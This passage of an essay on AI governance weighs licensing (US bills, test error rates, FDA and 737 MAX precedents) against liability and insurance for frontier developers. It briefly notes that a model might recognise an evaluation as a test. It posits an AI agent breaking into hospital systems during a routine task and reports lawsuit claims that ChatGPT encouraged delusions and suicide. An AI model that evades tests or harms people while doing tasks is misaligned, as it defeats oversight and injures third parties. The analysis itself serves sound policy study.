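| Senate negotiators' bill (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar) | The government could block the release of some unsafe models; companies could go to court | No published text in mid-September |
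| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A ban on releasing superintelligence, and a pause in advanced development until a new agency exists | Introduced in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents | Introduced in July |
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | A ban on models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist | Planned |

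The FRONTIER Act would license the organisations that assess developers, but not the developers' models. The secretary's emergency power resembles the power to revoke a licence, although developers would not have to apply for one. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

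An earlier draft of the same legislation, described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), would have required audits every six months and allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. These fines grow much faster than those in Illinois. If a company released a model three months early, one violation could cost it about $90 million. In the earlier invented example, the company gained $500 million from releasing early, after subtracting its expected share of the harm. Six such violations would cost about $540 million if detection were certain, so the company would do better to wait.

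The Senate negotiators also want to impose a *duty of care*, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. They were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Reuters report. This would move some of the burden of proof to companies. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing for a vote on their own AI bill.

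Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), which improves the prospects for binding rules. But ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, and overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, so even a popular bill will need Republican support. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic as chilly.

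### How often a good test would be wrong

Suppose developers submit 20 models a year and one of them is unacceptably dangerous. The authority's test is right 90% of the time for both dangerous and acceptable models. It catches the dangerous model with a probability of 90%, but on average it also blocks 10% of the 19 acceptable ones, or 1.9 a year. The share of refusals that are correct is

0.9 / (0.9 + 1.9) ≈ 32%

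About two in three refusals would therefore be mistakes, even with a test that most people would call accurate. This happens because acceptable models far outnumber dangerous ones. The licence would still cut the share of dangerous models on the market from one in 20 to about one in 170.

A second test could reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. The figures below assume that the two tests' errors are independent.

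| Rule | Dangerous models blocked per year | Acceptable models blocked per year | Refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 0.90 | 1.90 | 32% |
| Block if both tests fail | 0.81 | 0.19 | 81% |
| Block if either test fails | 0.99 | 3.61 | 22% |

In practice the tests would share some mistakes. A model that recognises one team's test as a test may well recognise another's.

Which rule is best depends on what each mistake costs. In the earlier invented example, a three-month delay cost a developer $1 billion and releasing a dangerous model caused an expected $5 billion in harm, so blocking a dangerous model saves a net $4 billion. With one test, the yearly benefit is 0.9 × 4 − 1.9 × 1, or $1.7 billion. That is $85 million for each of the 20 models, about what a developer loses in eight days of delay. If the review delayed every model by longer than that, the licence would cost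 more than it saved.

But that calculation counts all of a developer's lost sales as a loss to society. If $0.8 billion of the $1 billion only moved to other companies, each three-month delay would cost society $0.2 billion, and the review could take about 90 days before its costs exceeded its benefits. A government designing a licence would therefore need to know how much the public loses when a model is late, as well as how accurate the tests are.

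The share of refusals that are correct is also a poor measure of whether a licence works. If developers knew a strict test was coming, they might fix their worst models before applying. The authority would then find fewer dangerous models, and a larger share of its refusals would be mistakes, even though the public would be safer.

### American drug approval after 1962

From 1938, an American drug company had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. If the agency did not object within a set time, normally 60 days, the company could start selling. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, used this power to hold back thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children in other countries. Congress responded to the disaster in 1962 by requiring companies to prove from well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and by banning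 sales until the FDA had actively approved it.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) examined the effects of the 1962 law. About 40 genuinely new drugs had reached the American market each year between 1948 and 1962. His statistical model of that period, based mainly on the size of the drug market, predicted about 41 a year afterwards, but the actual average was 16. He also looked for signs that the law had kept out bad drugs. If doctors had often been fooled before 1962, sales of the older drugs should have fallen as doctors learned the truth, but he found little evidence of this. He concluded that patients had lost far more from missing good drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones, and that the net loss was like a 5–10% tax on their drug spending.

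The number of new drugs had already been falling since about 1959, which complicates this conclusion. The easiest discoveries may have been running out, and thalidomide may have made companies more careful even without the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, tried to separate these causes by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not then require proof that drugs worked. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell roughly sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and threefold in Britain. This comparison suggests that the American law reduced innovation, but that something else also reduced it in both countries.

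A count of new drugs also gives a cure the same weight as a minor variation on an existing pill. Peltzman's evidence from sales depends on doctors being able to tell when a drug doesn't work. The FDA's review of drugs approved before 1962 suggests that doctors often could not. By 1984 the agency had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, nearly a third, although doctors had been prescribing many of them for years.

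There is less evidence on safety. Thalidomide shows that a power to withhold approval can prevent a disaster, but Kelsey used the weaker law of 1938, so the case does not show what the 1962 changes added. Research on the speed of approval is more informative. Since 1992 companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency has agreed to deadlines in return. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster approval had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn or given a serious warning later. FDA researchers disputed some of the data. The two studies suggest that extra staff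 can speed up approval with an acceptable loss of safety, while a deadline without enough staff may lead reviewers to make mistakes.

Peltzman's finding is a serious warning for AI, because a regulator has little to fear from delaying good products. People harmed by an approved drug can complain, but people who die waiting for a drug usually never know that it would have saved them. An AI agency would have the same reason to refuse too often. However, an unsafe drug mostly harms the people who take it, and regulators have time to withdraw it, whereas a frontier model could kill people who never used it. That justifies accepting more wrong refusals for AI than for drugs, but only for the catastrophic risks that the licence is meant to control.

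### How the 737 MAX was approved

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Amodei's model for an AI regulator, has to certify every new type of airliner before anyone can sell it. It certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes then crashed, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and one by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing 346 people in all.

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. At Boeing around 1,500 people worked in this system, and the FAA office that supervised them had about 45. The inspector general of the Department of Transportation (2020) found that the FAA had initially delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91 plans.

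Both crashes involved software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. In Boeing's early design, the software worked only at high speed, needed two kinds of sensor reading to activate, and could move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds. The software could now activate based on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and could repeatedly move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. If that sensor failed, the software could keep forcing the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up.

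Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise such a fault and respond within about four seconds. The House transportation committee's 2020 report, *Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this but did not tell the agency. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know how powerful the software had become.

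According to the inspector general, the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change to MCAS, but its key certification engineers did not. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in 2019 that nobody had assessed MCAS as a complete function. Descriptions of its effects were scattered across several documents, and the FAA understood too little about it to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate.

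The House committee blamed Boeing's mistaken assumptions and secrecy, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It also found signs of regulatory capture. FAA specialists wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables, but FAA managers overruled them after Boeing objected. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived possible undue pressure.

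The FAA was also slow to withdraw the MAX's permission to fly. In December 2018, after the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a software fix. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and the second crash came three months later. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, two days after China had. An agency that has approved a product may be reluctant to admit that the approval was wrong.

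Since then Congress has given the FAA more control over which of the manufacturers' employees may act on its behalf, and has required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. The MAX shows that the power to refuse approval is of little use when the regulator does not know what it is approving. It does not show that certification is useless, because it is one failure in an industry with a very good record.

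The same could easily happen with AI. A developer might train a model further after the evaluators finished, or connect it to powerful new tools, much as Boeing strengthened MCAS after its early assessment. An AI licence would therefore have to cover a particular version of a model with particular tools, and lapse when the developer made a significant change. The evaluators should report to the government as well as to the company. Anthropic's draft bill partly does this with its 72-hour rule, but it lets developers pay the evaluators directly as long as the fee does not depend on the findings. The Gujarat audits showed how unreliable reports can become when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

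### Capture, incumbents, China and delay

The 737 MAX supports the fear that a regulator will come to serve the companies it regulates. AI developers know far more about their models than any agency does, and Anthropic has already written a bill to regulate itself. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), advocacy groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen ask the Senate to let the government rather than AI companies set binding safety standards. That would help, but the FAA also set its own standards and still depended on Boeing to tell it whether the aircraft met them. An AI agency would need its own engineers, direct access to models and some tests that developers had not seen.

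A government could also abuse its power to grant licences. An administration might block a company because its chief executive had criticised the president, or approve a rival's model as a favour. This risk is one reason to have a court review each refusal. Under Anthropic's draft, the agency must win in court before a refusal takes effect. Letting the refusal stand while the judge considers it would protect the public better, but an unfairly treated company might lose months of sales.

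Another common complaint is that large companies want licences because small ones cannot afford them. A $20 million review would cost 4% of annual revenue for a company earning $500 million, but only 0.04% for one earning $50 billion. Under Anthropic's framework, the rules would apply only to developers of very large models that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. This would exempt most start-ups, though not one trying to catch up with the leaders, and charging fees in proportion to revenue would reduce the remaining disadvantage. President Trump, quoted by WLRN, doubts the companies' motives for a different reason, asking when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. If he is right that it could, the companies are unlikely to be seeking licences to protect their profits.

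Trump has also argued that strict rules could let China catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei's answer is to slow China down as well. He would block exports of chips and chip-making equipment, cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad and protect model weights better, to give American companies time to be more careful. His plan is plausible only if the controls work. Lau and colleagues report allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer, helped to supply restricted chips to China. Better controls could allow time for reviews lasting weeks, but probably not years. A licence could cover foreign models sold in the United States but could not stop a foreign company from training one at home.

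The hardest objection to answer is that licensing would be too slow. A review at the pace of Britain's offshore regulator would take longer than a leading model now stays ahead of its competitors. An agency with enough staff could save time by following a model through development, as METR does at Anthropic, and reading most of the evidence before the developer applies. The June draft of the House legislation would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office in charge of oversight, $300 million over three years. If the center spent all of that on reviewing 20 models a year, it would have $5 million for each.

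## Liability and insurance: making developers pay for harm

Letting victims sue after a model harms them avoids the delays that critics of licensing fear. But the threat of a lawsuit restrains a developer only if its managers expect that victims would win and that the company would pay roughly what the harm costs.

### What a victim has to prove

Suppose a developer releases an AI agent after one week of testing, although its engineers had requested three months because they did not understand some of the agent's behaviour. While doing a routine job for a customer, the agent breaks into a hospital's computers and causes $20 million in damage.

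If the hospital sues for *negligence*, it must prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and so caused the damage. The engineers' request is useful evidence of carelessness. But the hospital must also show that longer testing would probably have prevented the break-in, which is difficult if nobody knows how to find such faults.

Under *strict liability*, the hospital would have to prove that the agent caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. American law applies this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can seriously endanger others even when done carefully. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, gives blasting with dynamite as an example and argues that courts should treat frontier AI development similarly. Makers of defective products also face a kind of strict liability,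 but the hospital would then have to show that the agent was a product with a defective design. In many states this means comparing the design's risks with its benefits, which brings back much of the argument about reasonable care.

*Punitive damages* are added to compensation to punish the defendant. In California, a claimant needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety. The engineers' request matters most to this claim because it shows that the managers knew how little they understood.

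Plaintiffs suing OpenAI have tried to show that it knew of the risks. One woman alleges that OpenAI's automated safety system deactivated her stalker's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that an employee restored it the next day (complaint reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy, *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions*, 2026). A survivor of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that the company cut months of safety testing to one week to beat Google (Sutton, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*, 2026). Neither plaintiff has yet had to prove these claims at trial.

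### Where the threat of a lawsuit fails

A company is *judgment-proof* when its assets are too small to compensate its victims in full. Any harm beyond what it can pay for costs it nothing extra. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests asking whether frontier developers could pay about $20 billion in damages, most of which insurers could feasibly cover. The largest developers might now be able to pay that much, so the problem is greatest for rarer and larger catastrophes.

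Liability also deters developers less when victims cannot trace harm to the developer that caused it. If victims can prove a developer's responsibility in only one case in four, the developer expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm it causes. Courts could correct this by awarding four times the value of the harm whenever a victim wins, but they would need to know what share of cases goes unproved.

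Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters so severe that compensation would not be feasible. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be no working court, or nobody left to sue. A developer that considers only its legal bills can therefore ignore the risk of such disasters.

### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

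Weil wants courts to make developers pay for the risk of uninsurable disasters before they happen. If a model causes a smaller harm that reveals such a risk, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Courts would have to allow these damages even without proof of malice or recklessness.

The earlier invented example can show how this works. Early release earned the developer an extra $1 billion and carried a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in harm, of which it could pay $50 billion. The expected harm that nobody could collect is 1% of the other 450 billion, or 4.5 billion. Suppose the same fault also has a 30% chance of causing a smaller incident with $100 million in damage, and that at most one of the two events happens. The punitive damages for the smaller incident would be

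4.5 billion / 0.30 = 15 billion dollars

The developer's expected cost is then 0.30 × 15.1 + 0.01 × 50 = 5.03 billion dollars, which equals the expected harm from both events. Early release is no longer profitable, and the developer would usually have to pay while it still had the money.

This works only if small incidents are fairly likely, because if their chance were below about 9%, the award would exceed the company's $50 billion. The court also has to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. An estimate of 0.1% instead of 1% would make the punitive damages $1.5 billion, and an estimate of 10% would make them $150 billion. Experts might defend either estimate in front of a jury. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) therefore doubts that such a noisy signal would make developers more careful.

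The same paper warns that the awards might violate the US Constitution's Due Process Clause. The Supreme Court ruled in State Farm v. Campbell (2003) that punitive damages far above a single-digit multiple of compensation would rarely be constitutional. In the example, punitive damages are 150 times compensation, so Weil's proposal would probably need a major change in the law.

A developer might also learn to prevent the small incidents without reducing the larger danger. If a cheap filter cut the chance of a small incident from 30% to 3%, the expected punitive damages would fall from 4.5 billion to 0.45 billion, even though the chance of catastrophe stayed at 1%. Weil concedes this in a discussion of his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He argues that courts should give heavy weight to how closely the two risks move together, so that developers pay most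 for incidents they can prevent only by making the model safer in general. This is right in principle, but the jury would also have to estimate how closely the risks are linked, which even specialists may not know.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. It also doesn't require an official to decide in advance which precautions are best. But his scheme depends on a court's estimate of the risk, just as a licence depends on a regulator's.

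### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

If the law required every developer to carry insurance, victims could collect even if the company went bankrupt. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. According to Harvard College (2026), Weil would require more cover as a model's potentially dangerous abilities grow. But an insurer that charged every developer the same would make things worse, because developers would no longer bear the cost of their own mistakes.

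The United States has required insurance for nuclear reactors since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. If an accident releases radiation, compensation comes from the following layers of funding.

| Layer | Who pays | Roughly how much |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | Up to $500 million |
| Industry pool | The operators of all American reactors, after the accident | Up to $166 million per reactor, or $15.8 billion from about 95 reactors |
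| Harm above the cap | Taxpayers, if Congress agrees; otherwise the victims | No fixed amount |

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that the cap limits what the industry pays but not the harm an accident can do. About $84 billion of a $100 billion accident would fall outside the first two layers. The careless operator would pay as much per reactor into the pool as its most careful competitor. This gives operators a reason to watch one another, but it weakens each one's reason to spend on its own safety.

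Reactor operators have reasons besides liability to be careful, because an accident can destroy the plant. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million for claims and legal costs, while the clean-up cost nearly $1 billion. An AI developer would still have its model after the model harmed someone else, so a liability cap might weaken the developer's caution more than a reactor operator's.

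*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes adapting the liability system for nuclear power to frontier AI. Developers would be strictly liable for certain catastrophes, up to a cap set well above what they could pay from their own assets, and would have to carry insurance. Nobody else would be liable, which would keep premiums down by reducing the number of lawsuits. The drawback is that other businesses would have less reason to be careful, for example when giving an AI agent access to a power grid.

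*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* instead proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers according to their risk. It argues that this is better than Weil's punitive damages because developers could see more clearly from the charges which risks to reduce. It acknowledges that governments could not pay for an existential disaster either.

### What insurers will cover in 2026

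The private market falls far short of providing this much cover. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, says the reinsurer Munich Re covers AI model errors up to $50 million. The biggest developers want billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but George Lewin-Smith of the AI insurer Testudo says it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

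Most existing cover is "silent", meaning that an ordinary business policy neither includes nor excludes AI. The law firm Jones Day explains in *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) that many AI losses still fall under such policies. But since January insurers have been able to use a standard clause that excludes injury and damage arising from generative AI (National Law Review, *The New AI Coverage Fight*). Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed across 49 states by mid-2026. Filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option to use it. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that it will advise clients to use other insurers if they add the exclusion to their policies.

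Specialist AI policies have gaps too. Some cover only a named model used for its stated purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which would rule out most frontier models. Insurers often test a model before they sell cover, so even a small policy brings some outside scrutiny. But an insurer with $50 million at stake has little reason to investigate a danger that could cost $500 billion.

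David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurance could help enforce the voluntary White House accord. If staff reported a safety problem internally, an insurer could sometimes refuse to cover the company's directors for personal liability. Directors would then have a strong reason to act on reports, but also a reason to discourage staff from writing them.

### The lawsuits so far

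A California court is handling twelve cases against OpenAI together. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate testing. Rulings in these cases may settle legal questions that would also matter after a catastrophe, although the cases themselves do not concern catastrophic risk. As of 1 December, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, the cases were still in court and no finding of fault had been reported.

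An early question is whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with her claim against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over her 14-year-old son's suicide. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*, the ruling treats the app as a product when the fault is in its design rather than in the ideas it expresses. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. The disagreement matters less because the case settled before the judge considered the merits and the ruling does not bind other courts. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service in the California cases. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reports that the company told a Florida federal court in October that ChatGPT cannot be a product. In late November OpenAI asked the court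 to dismiss the amended Florida State University suits.

Social media cases give claimants some encouragement. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube because the jury had evidence that design features, rather than other users' posts, had harmed a child (Mondaq, *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*). Meta expects to win on appeal.

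Governments and campaigners have brought broader claims. In October eight states sued OpenAI, mainly for claiming that its products were safe when they were not. Iowa has a separate claim about how the company tested autonomous agents (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two other groups joined, targets OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. The groups quote the companies' warnings about catastrophe as evidence that the companies know the danger. They want a court order rather than damages, which avoids the problem of companies being unable to pay. But they must persuade a judge to act largely on harm that has not happened yet.

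Some companies have changed their products after being sued. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the parents of a 16-year-old sued over his suicide. Character Technologies stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 that November, about a year after the Florida suit. Both companies were also under pressure from regulators and the press, so the lawsuits may not have been the main cause. There is no well-documented case of a developer delaying a frontier model, or strengthening its protection against catastrophic misuse, because of a claim for damages.

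### What medical malpractice law shows about deterrence

Better evidence on whether liability makes people careful comes from American medicine. In *Defensive Medicine*, Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) used a rule in the military health system that barred active-duty soldiers from suing over negligent treatment in military hospitals. The soldiers' relatives could sue, as could soldiers treated in civilian hospitals. They compared these groups and also used closures of hospitals on military bases, which moved patients into civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health. When patients could not sue, spending on hospital care was about 5% lower, and patients did no worse on any outcome the researchers measured. Doctors therefore seem to respond to the threat of a lawsuit, but partly by providing care that does not help.

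Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) reached a conclusion more favourable to liability in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*. They compared hospitals in five states that, between 2003 and 2005, capped damages for harms such as pain and suffering with hospitals in states without new caps, and found that preventable errors became more common after the caps. Frakes and Anupam Jena (2016) found no decline in care after caps in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, but they found signs that care improved when states began to hold doctors to a higher standard. The standard a court applies may therefore matter as much as the size of the award. If courts judged an AI developer only against the usual practices of its competitors, negligence claims would do little to improve testing across the industry.

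These studies support the idea that lawsuits could make developers more careful about common and traceable harms, such as a chatbot's effect on a suicidal teenager or an agent's break-in at a hospital. They provide much less evidence about catastrophes. Hospitals see errors often enough to learn which precautions work, and a single claim rarely exceeds what they and their insurers can pay. A developer may never see the disaster it is supposed to prevent. Like some doctors, it might respond to the threat of lawsuits by adding tests and paperwork that would look good in court, even if they didn't make the model safer.
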